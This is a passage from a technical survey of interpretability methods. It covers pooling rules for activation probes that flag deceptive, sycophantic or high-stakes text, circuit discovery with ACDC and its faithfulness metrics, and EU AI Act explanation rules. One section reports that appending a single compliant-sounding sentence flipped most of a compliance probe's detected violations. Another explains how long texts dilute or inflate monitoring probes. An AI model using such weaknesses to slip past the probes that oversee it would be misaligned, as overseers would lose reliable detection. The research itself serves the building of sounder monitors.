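An analyst who cannot justify one value of $k$ can search at several and apply the same independent test to the results. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with two values. Earlier work had found that small networks can represent a belief, meaning a probability distribution over three hidden states, as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state and points inside stand for mixtures. Levinson looked for such triangles, and their equivalents with more corners, in Gemma 2 9B.

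The search grouped latents whose directions lie close to a common low-dimensional plane. One run divided the 16,384 latents of one SAE into 512 clusters, with an average of 32 latents each, and a separate run divided them into 768, with an average of about 21. Eight clusters from the first run and five from the second had activations that fitted the expected shape well enough to become candidates.

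Latents that respond to different contexts can form a triangle without representing any mixture. Levinson therefore tested whether a position in the triangle predicted the probabilities of 50 possible next tokens better than the best single latent in the cluster. One version of the test used positions near the corners, and another used positions in the interior. Four of the eight candidates from the first run passed at least one version, as did one of the five from the second. These numbers are too small to show that one resolution works better than the other.

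As a control, Levinson applied the same screening to randomly formed clusters. Only three passed, and none of the three passed the prediction test. (The caption of the results table mentions one that did, but the figures in the table do not show it.) These failures are weak evidence because, even if random clusters passed the prediction test as often as the real candidates did, all three would fail nearly a quarter of the time. The screening results are stronger evidence, since 13 real clusters passed and only three random ones did.

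Levinson does not report whether the two runs found the same structures. Lists of latents are published for three of the five successful clusters, one from the 768-cluster run and two from the 512-cluster run. The first shares no latents with the other two, but its label is similar to that of a fourth successful cluster, also from the 512-cluster run, whose latents are not published. Both labels refer to grammatical person, the difference between "I", "you" and "they". The two clusters could be the same structure at two resolutions, or they could be unrelated. Comparing their latents would be a first step towards finding out.

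## Pooling over tokens when reading a model's activations

A language model computes activations at every token, but an auditor usually wants one verdict on a whole text, such as whether a reply is deceptive or a request is dangerous. Pooling combines the per-token values into a single value. The best pooling rule depends on where in the text the evidence lies, how long the text is and how the researchers trained the detector.

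### How a probe scores a text

Most of these detectors are linear probes. A linear probe consists of a direction $w$ in the space of activations, and it gives a token with activation $a_t$ the score

$$s_t = w \cdot a_t$$

Researchers find $w$ using texts labelled as having or lacking some property. They can subtract the average activation of texts without the property from that of texts with it, or use logistic regression, which chooses the $w$ whose scores best predict the labels. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of scoring a text of $T$ tokens.

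| Pooling rule | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $s_T$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=i}^{i+W-1} s_t$ |
| Softmax weighting | $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, with $\alpha_t = e^{s_t/\phi} / \sum_j e^{s_j/\phi}$ |
| Learned attention | $\sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot a_t)$, with $\alpha_t = e^{q \cdot a_t} / \sum_j e^{q \cdot a_j}$ |

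The rolling mean averages the scores in every stretch of $W$ consecutive tokens (40 in the experiments) and keeps the highest average. Softmax weighting gives high-scoring tokens more weight. It approaches the mean when the temperature $\phi$ is very large and the maximum when $\phi$ is very small. Learned attention uses one direction, $q$, to weight each token and another, $v$, to score it.

Because the probe is linear, averaging the token scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring the average. With the maximum, the order of these steps can change the result, and researchers use the name "max pooling" for both orders. Some take the largest token score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) instead takes the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens and applies the probe to the result. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0)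 and (0, 1), and the probe's weight vector $w$ is (1, −1). The token scores are 1 and −1, so their maximum is 1. Taking the maximum of each coordinate gives (1, 1), an activation neither token had, which scores 0.

Analysts also choose which tokens to pool. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of 19 pooling rules, includes one that averages only the tokens in names and another that averages only the last token of each word. A third splits the text into four consecutive chunks, averages each chunk, and then averages the four results. This equals the ordinary mean if the chunks are the same length. Otherwise, tokens in shorter chunks count for more, as people in small areas did in Wong's unweighted averages.

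### Two strong tokens or two hundred weak ones

Suppose each text has 200 tokens and each token's score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. In texts without the property, the scores are only noise. In texts with the property, the signal adds either 5 to each of two tokens' scores or 0.3 to every token's score.

| | Signal of 5 on two tokens | Signal of 0.3 on every token |
|---|---|---|
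| Shift in the mean | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Shift in standard deviations of the mean | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| AUROC with the mean | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| AUROC with the maximum | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| AUROC with the last token | about 0.5, or above 0.999 if it carries the signal | 0.58 |

Averaging over 200 tokens reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.07, but it also divides the strong signal on two tokens by 100. Taking the maximum keeps that signal. The highest of 200 noise scores is about 2.7 on average, while the higher of the two signal tokens is about 5.6. But adding 0.3 to every token's score raises the maximum by only 0.3, less than the maximum's standard deviation of about 0.4.

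The other rules fall in between. Averaging over a window of 40 tokens leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. Two neighbouring signal tokens raise their window's average by 0.25, or 1.6 standard deviations, and a signal of 0.3 on every token raises it by 1.9 standard deviations. With a window of two tokens, the strong signal would raise the average by 7 standard deviations. Softmax weighting with a temperature of 1 gives the two strong tokens about half of the weight, but a temperature of 5 gives them less than 3%, which is close to the plain mean.

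Real tokens are not independent, and this hurts the mean most. If every pair of tokens in a text had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the mean would be 0.32 instead of 0.07, so a signal of 0.3 on every token would shift the mean by less than one standard deviation.

### Where the signal sits

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which the model's output could lead to significant harm. They used activations from Llama 3.3 70B on messages written by GPT-4o, and tested the probes on six other datasets. Pooling with learned attention, softmax weighting or the mean worked best, with small differences between them, while using only the last token consistently worked poorly. The researchers say this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means did nearly as well as the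 best methods on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because particular words revealed the stakes there.

Learned attention can put the most weight on the wrong tokens. In one request, the probe scored "jammer" as high-stakes but gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the request as low-stakes.

Comparing several behaviours in the same model gives better evidence that location matters. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) does this with Llama 3.1 8B. For high-stakes conversations unlike those used in training, the three probes that used every token had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, while the two last-token probes had 0.69. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, a last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.88 on a new subject, and the mean-pooled probes did worst.

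The reversal occurred because the sycophancy replies followed a template and usually differed only in the final word, which either repeated the user's mistake or corrected it. Averaging mixed that word with many that were the same in both versions. Learned attention performed about as well as using the last token because it could give the informative word more weight, which reached 38% in one example.

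Formatting tokens can cause the same dilution. In the high-stakes training data, they made up 53% of the tokens and were identical in both classes, so Bajwa and Poesio left them out. If such tokens carry no signal, including them roughly halves the difference between the class averages.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) compared pooling methods on texts that combine a written rule with a case that may violate it. Their probe for Llama 3.2 1B used the difference between class averages, and they tested it in 20 areas of regulation. The last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, the maximum over tokens 0.885 and the mean over all tokens 0.853. Averaging only the response tokens gave 0.932, so most of the mean's loss relative to the last token, about four-fifths, came from including tokens outside the response.

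The gap is larger than it looks, because 0.5 is too low a baseline. Random directions reached 0.71 on average when the researchers picked the best layer for each one. In nine of the 20 areas, the mean over all tokens did not clearly beat a random-direction baseline.

The last token's advantage depended on the order of the text. When Sadhu and colleagues rearranged the texts to end with the rule instead of the case, the last-token probe's AUROC fell to 0.668. Appending one sentence in the style of a compliant text reversed the probe's classification of 72% of the violations it had caught, but changed only 3% of the classifications made by a word-frequency detector. If a probe reads only one position, anyone who controls the text there has a way to mislead it.

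Closely related tasks can favour different pooling rules. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, using the last token worked best for recognising environmental content, while taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens worked best for social and governance content. All the activation-based methods did well on the environmental task, so the choice of rule may have mattered less there.

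An audit that tests only a few models and datasets can also miss the effect of the pooling choice. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model's answer was right from how widely its attention heads (the components that draw information from other tokens) spread their attention. They tried the mean, maximum and minimum over tokens on three datasets with two models. In five of the six combinations, the AUROCs of the mean and the maximum were within 0.02 of each other. In the sixth, medical questions answered by Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.95 for the mean, 0.87 for the maximum and 0.73 for the minimum.

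### Training with one rule and scoring with another

When taking the maximum over tokens gives a poor result, the probe's training may be the cause. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested probes for truthful answers and for positive reviews in three models. Using the last token gave AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.983. Using the maximum gave AUROCs that were 0.04 to 0.10 lower in all six cases.

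In this comparison, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the direction to last-token activations and applied it to every token. These language models process text from left to right, so an activation in the middle of a text reflects only the text up to that point. Activations there can have a different average and spread from those at the last token. Suppose a probe gives −1 to false answers and +1 to true ones at the last token, but gives 3 to every comma. Any answer with a comma then has a maximum score of at least 3, whether it is true or false.

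The result therefore shows that a direction fitted at one position may not work at others. Sadeghi and Becker did not test directions fitted to all the tokens, and they caution against concluding that such directions would do worse. When they refitted the direction to the averaged activations, most of the loss disappeared. The mean was 0.01 to 0.02 worse than the last token for truthfulness and slightly, but not significantly, better for sentiment. They suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because it is spread over a whole review.

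The order of the steps can even reverse the ranking of two pooling rules. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studies how to detect hallucinations, or false statements by a model, using a small neural network placed either before or after pooling. The maximum did worse than the mean in nine of 12 settings when pooling came first, but better in all 12 when the network was applied to each token first. For Llama 3.3 70B on a set of trivia questions, applying the network first raised the maximum's AUROC from 0.880 to 0.937, while the mean's went from 0.913 to 0.911. The likely reason is that, as in the example of (1, 0) and (0, 1), taking the maximum of each coordinate first combines values from different tokens, so the network never receives the activation of any actual token.

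McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean did best with small training sets, while learned attention and softmax weighting needed more data to overtake it. Auditors may have very few positive examples of the behaviours they worry about most. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using as few as one positive example. They used all the pooling rules described here except the rolling mean.

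With 1 to 10 positive examples, using hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. Learned attention was an exception on the spam task, where its AUROC was lower with the extra negatives. With so few positives, none can be held out to compare pooling rules, and choosing a rule on the test data would overstate its performance.

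### Detecting a token and detecting a text

The strongest evidence for the maximum comes from *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well each rule detects concepts in text and in images, where each token is a patch of the picture. On three text datasets, the maximum had F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.70, compared with 0.28 to 0.52 for the mean and 0.21 to 0.45 for the last token. The researchers chose the best layer and cut-off for each rule separately on validation data, so the other rules were not tested with settings that suited only the maximum.

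Many of these concepts, such as a person in a photograph, occupy only part of the input, whereas the truth of a short answer may not be settled until its last word. The result therefore does not contradict the advantage that Sadeghi and Becker found for the last token.

Goldberg and colleagues also show that a probe can be poor at labelling tokens but good at labelling whole inputs. On one set of images, they chose a cut-off that only 2% of tokens from images without the concept exceeded. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to the concept exceeded this cut-off. Yet most images with the concept contained at least one token above it, which is all that a detector of whole images needs.

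If 2% of unrelated tokens pass the cut-off, an input with 200 of them produces about four false detections. A text-level or image-level detector therefore needs a stricter cut-off than a token-level one. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's own tokens passed, and it got worse with looser cut-offs.

To explain why a few tokens stand out, Goldberg and colleagues analyse an attention head that looks for a concept and also adds more of it. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, its new score is

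$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij} s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. A token with a high score pays more attention to other tokens with high scores, so it gains more than a token with a low score. The gaps between tokens therefore grow. When a few tokens are already far above the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest. After enough layers, nearly all the attention of the high-scoring tokens goes to the single highest one, and the relative differences among them fade. The researchers found heads of roughly this kind for every concept in every model they studied. Disabling these heads reduced the gap between the top tokens and the others more than disabling random heads did. The theory does not explain how the first few tokens get ahead.

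In longer texts, using the maximum produces more false alarms, and using the mean makes a short signal easier to miss. With the noise from the earlier example, about one token in 32,000 scores above 4, so a maximum with a cut-off of 4 would wrongly flag 0.6% of texts with 200 tokens but 27% of texts with 10,000. The mean doesn't have this false-alarm problem, but two tokens with a signal of 5 shift the mean of a 10,000-token text by only 0.001, a tenth of the mean's standard deviation. If a weak signal is present on every token, the mean detects it better in longer texts because the noise averages out over more tokens.

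*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for monitoring Google's Gemini models raised too many alarms on long texts when they pooled tokens with learned attention. It also reports that a weighted average can dilute harmful content that takes up only a small part of a text. The proposed probe has several sets of attention weights, but when scoring a text it uses the highest token score for each set instead of the weighted average. Another version uses the highest rolling average. The developers did not always use the maximum in training, so they accepted some mismatch between training and scoring.

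Results on short texts are a weak guide to these cases. Sadhu and colleagues compared pooling rules on texts of at most 512 tokens, and Sadeghi and Becker applied their probes to only the first 120 words of each review. An auditor of long documents needs to compare the rules on texts as long as those the detector will process, with the signal placed at different points.

### Averaging explanations or perturbing whole words

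Input attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output, raises a similar problem. In speech, the parts can be single audio samples, often 16,000 per second. Researchers usually want an explanation in terms of words, so they can average the sample scores within each word or change whole words and measure the effect on the output.

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. They trained nine copies of a speech model for each of three tasks: identifying a speaker's gender, the speaker's identity and the intent of a spoken command. The copies for each task started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their random seeds. All the copies were right about 99% of the time or more and agreed on almost every recording, so a reliable method should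 give them similar explanations.

For each of the 36 pairs of copies, the researchers measured how much the top 20% of the attribution scores overlapped. Random scores would overlap by about 20%. At the finest level, the overlap was mostly below 60%. Even after averaging within words, which might smooth out noise, the overlap for spoken commands never exceeded 60%. When the researchers perturbed whole words instead, the overlap for commands was much higher. Both approaches rank words, so having fewer units to rank cannot by itself explain the improvement.

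Redundancy can probably make an average of fine-grained scores miss an effect that a coarser intervention would detect. Suppose a model recognises the word "lights" as long as at least one of ten short stretches of sound is intact. Silencing any one of them alone changes nothing, so each score is about zero, and so is their average. Silencing all ten changes the output, which shows that the word matters. The average summarises only the effects of separate small changes, and these may not add up to the effect of one large change.

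The coarse units must also suit the task. Perturbing whole words did not make explanations consistently reliable for gender or speaker identity, probably because clues to a person's voice are spread across the whole recording. Agreement between copies does not prove that an explanation is correct, since a method could select the same wrong word every time.

A probe's highest-scoring token shows where the probe found its evidence, but not whether the model used it. Testing that requires changing the token, or the whole phrase if several tokens carry the same information, and checking whether the model's output changes.

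## Circuits described by components or by connections

Researchers find circuits by ablating parts of a network and observing how the output changes. They can describe a circuit as a list of components or of the connections between them. The same circuit can score 12% under one description and 97% under the other.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

A language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each component reads from the residual stream, a running total to which it then adds its own output, so its input is a sum of outputs from earlier components. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output. The graph for Pythia-1.4b has 80,581 edges.

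Automated methods prune this graph. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs pairs of prompts, each with a clean prompt and a corrupted one that lacks the information the task requires. For each edge, it replaces the message from the clean prompt with the message from the corrupted one. If this barely changes the model's output probabilities, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. The result can depend on the order in which edges are tested, because if two edges do the same job, ACDC can delete the first one it tests but must then keep the second.

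Researchers judge the result in three ways. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output when they ablate everything else. Sufficiency is how often the circuit alone gives the right answer. To test necessity, they ablate the circuit and keep the rest, which should destroy the behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a common formula for faithfulness:

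$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, measured for the circuit $C$, the full model $M$, and a model with every unit ablated, $\varnothing$. A perfect circuit scores 1.

The unit of a circuit can be a layer, a component, an edge, a neuron or an SAE latent. Researchers can also restrict any of these to particular token positions.

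### Two ways to score the same circuit

Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges the discovery method selected. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge.

Suppose a network has three components, A, B and C. The input feeds A and C. A sends messages to B and directly to the answer, while B and C send messages only to the answer. On a clean prompt, A's direct message adds 3 to the right answer's score, and B and C add 1 each, for a total of 5. Corrupted messages add nothing, and B adds nothing unless it receives A's clean message.

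| Selected edges | Edge-level score | Source-level score |
|---|---|---|
| input–A, A–B, B–answer | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| input–A, A–answer, B–answer | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| input–A, A–B, A–answer, B–answer | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The first circuit omits A's direct message, which contributes more than all the others combined. Source-level scoring restores it because A has another selected edge. The source-level score depends only on which components send a selected message, so all three circuits get the same score. This score is usually higher than the edge-level score, but if A's direct message lowered the right answer's score, restoring it would make the first circuit look worse.

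### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into such a test:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths;
- what to put in place of the original activations;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
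- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six choices. The discoverers of the best-known circuit, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", specified it by its edges but tested it by ablating components.

The replacement value determines what information an ablation removes. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt in a dataset. Replacing its output with the dataset's mean changes nothing, while replacing it with zero removes a signal that later components may rely on. The component can therefore seem irrelevant under mean ablation and essential under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to choices like these, and concluded that the scores partly reflect the researchers' methods. Software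 such as *CircuitKIT* (2026), a library of thirteen discovery algorithms and six diagnostics, has since made it easier to vary those methods.

### Different circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models use different circuits for rare and common words. The prompts contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target word. In the corrupted prompts, other random words replaced the repeated five.

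They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data, with 703 words and the same mix of word lengths in each band. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each band and the control, they ran ACDC on three separate sets of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Every circuit outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and ablating it reduced accuracy to almost zero.

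The table gives the main results. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The core consists of the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer efficiency | Core accuracy, edge-level | Core accuracy, source-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% | 29.5% | 51.3% |
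| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% | 61.8% | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 51.4% | 98.9% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% | 41.7% | 99.1% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% | 12.4% | 97.4% |

In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from different word-frequency bands typically share 37% of their combined edges, while two from the same band share 39%. The gap is statistically clear in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but much less than run-to-run variation does. A researcher who extracted only one circuit per band could mistake this variation for a difference in how the model handles rare and common words.

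### Whether the circuits do different things

To test whether the differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core and added edges from one band's circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, these edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by an average of 73.3 points on the others. The ratio of the second gain to the first, called transfer efficiency, was 97%. Random edges added 1 to 3 points. The researchers use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that have different edges without reliable evidence that they compute different things.

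The paper describes the added edges as those selected in only one condition. But in every model the gain equals the difference between the core and the full circuit, so the test appears to have added all the circuit's edges outside the core, including those shared by several conditions. If so, the figures of 81% to 97% show that whole circuits transfer well, but provide less evidence about the edges unique to one band.

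Relaxing the definition of the core gives better evidence about those edges. In Pythia-1.4b, edges selected in all five conditions give an accuracy of only 12.4%, compared with 87.9% for full circuits. Edges selected in at least three conditions close at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70m, so the edges unique to one band add almost nothing. Random variation between runs can produce this pattern. If each useful edge has a 0.8 probability of being selected in each run, only 33% of the useful edges appear in all five runs, but 94% appear in at least three. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend running at least three extractions and keeping the edges selected in most of them.

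Averaging over bands also hides a difference in how well circuits transfer from rare to common words and the reverse. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands had an accuracy of 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands had an accuracy of only 71.7% on the rare ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since ACDC kept more edges for rare words. Circuits for common words may leave out edges that rare words need. The circuits would then differ in what they can do, but this would not show that they use separate mechanisms.

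Circuits also still did slightly better on their own condition, by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this advantage a by-product of using activations from corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But with zeros, circuits in the three largest models got almost every answer wrong, so the test could not have detected an advantage in those models. With mean activations, their advantage was 5 to 7 points, larger than before but too variable to be statistically significant. The circuits may therefore be modestly specialized. The same comparison supports the warning of Miller and colleagues, since the Pythia-1.4b circuits scored 88% with corrupted activations, about 14% with means and under 1% with zeros.

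Another test swapped activations between prompts from different bands in the full model. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. The researchers made the swap at the layer where it worked best, which was the last layer in two of these models and close to it in the others. The activation largely encodes the answer by then, so the high rate is weak evidence about how the model found it.

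### What source-level scoring hides

In Pythia-1.4b, the core's accuracy is 12.4% with edge-level scoring and 97.4% with source-level scoring. An analyst who used only the source-level score would think the core was almost complete, even though most of that accuracy comes from edges outside it.

The 85 points apply to the core, not to the circuits that ACDC found, which already reach 87.9% at edge level in this model. Source-level scoring could add at most 12 points to those circuits. It inflates the scores of incomplete circuits most, as in the three-component example, where the first circuit gained 3 points and the last gained none.

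Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that phantom specialization is visible only at edge level. This is true of the structural differences, because circuits with different edges can have the same components. But a transfer test with source-level scoring would probably also have found that the circuits work across bands. The main fault of source-level scoring is that it cannot distinguish a good circuit from a poor one.

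### A case with two real mechanisms

A method that never detects specialization would also have produced these results. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the later layers impaired only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers impaired only recall.

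In those six networks, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they rely on different kinds of component. It is less certain that it would detect a subtler division of labour in an ordinary language model.

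The researchers also extracted 75 circuits for a grammatical task, choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Across the three bands they could match for word length, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Pythia-410m was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger for this task, and in four of the five models the difference between transfer directions reversed. This supports the explanation based on circuit size. The researchers did not repeat the source-level comparison, so the inflation figures come only from the copying task.

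### Correlations that come from pooling models

Bayat Makou and colleagues also correlated measures of the circuits' structure, performance and internal representations. They report Simpson's paradox in 47 of 80 structure-performance pairs, 66 of 80 structure-representation pairs, and 40 of 64 representation-performance pairs. The groups they pooled were the five models, not the frequency bands.

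The share of attention heads in a circuit and the layer where a probe best identifies a word's frequency band have a rank correlation of −0.94 across all circuits, but the correlation averages +0.18 within models. The share of heads falls from 85% in Pythia-70m to 44% in Pythia-1.4b, while the best layer moves from halfway through the network to near the end. Circuits from the same model differ much less, so the pooled correlation mostly reflects differences between the five models.

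Many of the other cases are not strict reversals. The share of a circuit's edges that belong to the core has a pooled correlation of −0.96 with the best probe layer and an average correlation of −0.12 within models. The sign stays the same, but the paper still counts this case. Even the +0.18 may be noise, because there are only 12 circuits per model. If every within-model correlation were noise around zero, about half of the averages would have the opposite sign to the pooled value by chance. The counts are good evidence that the pooled correlations are misleading, but weak evidence that the relations are opposite within models.

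### Separating token positions

In these experiments, ACDC either keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt. If a model used the same edge at one position for rare words and at another for common ones, a circuit would keep that edge at both positions and transfer perfectly, even though the computations differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared how the estimated importance of shared edges was spread over positions, and found slightly less similarity between bands than within them. They did not extract separate circuits for each position, so specialization at the level of positions remains untested.

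*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with adding up an edge's effects over positions. Positive and negative effects can cancel, so an edge with an effect of +100 at one token and −98 at another gets a total of 2 and looks unimportant. The sum can also overestimate an edge's importance, so an edge with an effect of 1 at each of 20 tokens outranks an edge with an effect of 15 at a single token.

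They measured both problems in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Taking absolute values before adding over positions, which prevents cancellation, changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Using the largest effect at any position instead of the sum of absolute effects changed 17.5%. When they applied the same rule to different subsets of the data, fewer than 4% changed. Most of the top edges therefore stay the same, but switching rules changes over four times as many as sampling alone would.

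Their own method scores each edge separately at each position. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model must complete a later year, it reached similar faithfulness with far fewer edges, because it could drop an edge at positions where the model doesn't use it.

This works directly only if every prompt has the same layout. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues group tokens into spans with the same role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. Circuits based on spans still balanced size and faithfulness better than circuits that ignored position. But the method adds up the effects within each span, so opposite effects can cancel there too. Someone also has to decide where the spans begin and end, though the researchers found that a language model could do this about as well as people.

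### Neurons or latents

The edges in these circuits connect whole components, and a single attention head or MLP block can carry many signals. Two bands could therefore use the same edge for different signals, but Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test this. Circuits made of smaller units could reveal it. Many researchers have used SAE latents as these units because they expected circuits made of neurons to be too large to be useful.

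Arora and colleagues found that this expectation depended on which values researchers treated as neurons. An MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, then uses a matrix to mix the results into the block's output. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of that output as the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the values before the mixing step instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller on four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement. This is probably because the nonlinear function gives each of those values its own role, whereas the output coordinates are arbitrary mixtures.

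The method of ranking units also mattered. With integrated gradients, a standard way of estimating each unit's effect, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than latent circuits. With a newer method, RelP, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token position) were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and the difference from latents disappeared. Using neurons also avoids an SAE's reconstruction error and the need to choose a dictionary size.

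The evidence for this comes mainly from short template sentences, with 40 test pairs for each kind. A small circuit can also be hard to understand. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Some single neurons did have a clear role. For example, changing the strength of one made the model name the state instead of its capital for most of 50 such questions.

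The 200-neuron circuit is small only when measured by its number of components. The test that produced this figure kept all the connections among the selected neurons. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections instead, starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness just above 80%.

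## How the wording of an audit statement changes whether analysts agree

A circuit can contain thousands of connections, and few readers of an audit want a list of them, so they are more likely to get a short statement such as "the behaviour depends mainly on the early layers and involves many components". Turning circuits into statements is another form of grouping, in which circuits described by the same statement belong to the same group. Two analysts can find circuits with almost no connections in common and still write the same statement. They can also find nearly identical circuits and contradict each other, for instance if one circuit has ten early components and nine late ones while the other has nine early and ten late. Whether analysts agree therefore depends partly on the statements they can choose from.

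### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 11* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires technical documentation for every high-risk AI system before it goes on the market. High-risk systems include those for remote biometric identification. *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, including the "general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The documentation must also include an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers, the organisations using the system, interpret its outputs.

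The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that affects them. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give the explanation, not the system's provider.

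None of these provisions mentions circuits or specifies how detailed a description of the system's logic must be. A provider could probably comply without any interpretability research, but one that used a circuit as evidence would have to describe it in words.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the documentation rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws. It did not postpone the right to an explanation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the general starting date of August 2026 did not change, so this right appears to apply already. But it may have little practical effect until December 2027, when the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start.

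### Flip rate and modal share

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible version of an analysis and report how the conclusion varies. Psychologists developed the method because researchers make many arbitrary choices in reaching a result but usually report only one combination of them.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, applied a similar method to a study's claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They listed reasonable ways to select the storms, measure how feminine a name is and model the deaths, which gave 1,728 combinations. Most estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 37 of the analyses supported the original finding.

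When the conclusion is a statement rather than a number, two measures describe how much it varies. The flip rate is the chance that two different analyses, picked at random, give different statements. If $n_c$ of $N$ analyses give statement $c$, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The modal share is the share of analyses that give the most common statement.

Suppose five of ten analyses point to the early layers, three to the middle layers and two to the late layers. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analyses. The two analyses agree in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 pairs and differ in the other 62, so the flip rate is 62/90, or 0.69. The table shows how the flip rate changes when the auditor merges categories.

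| Possible statements | Split of the ten analyses | Flip rate | Modal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, middle, late | 5, 3, 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
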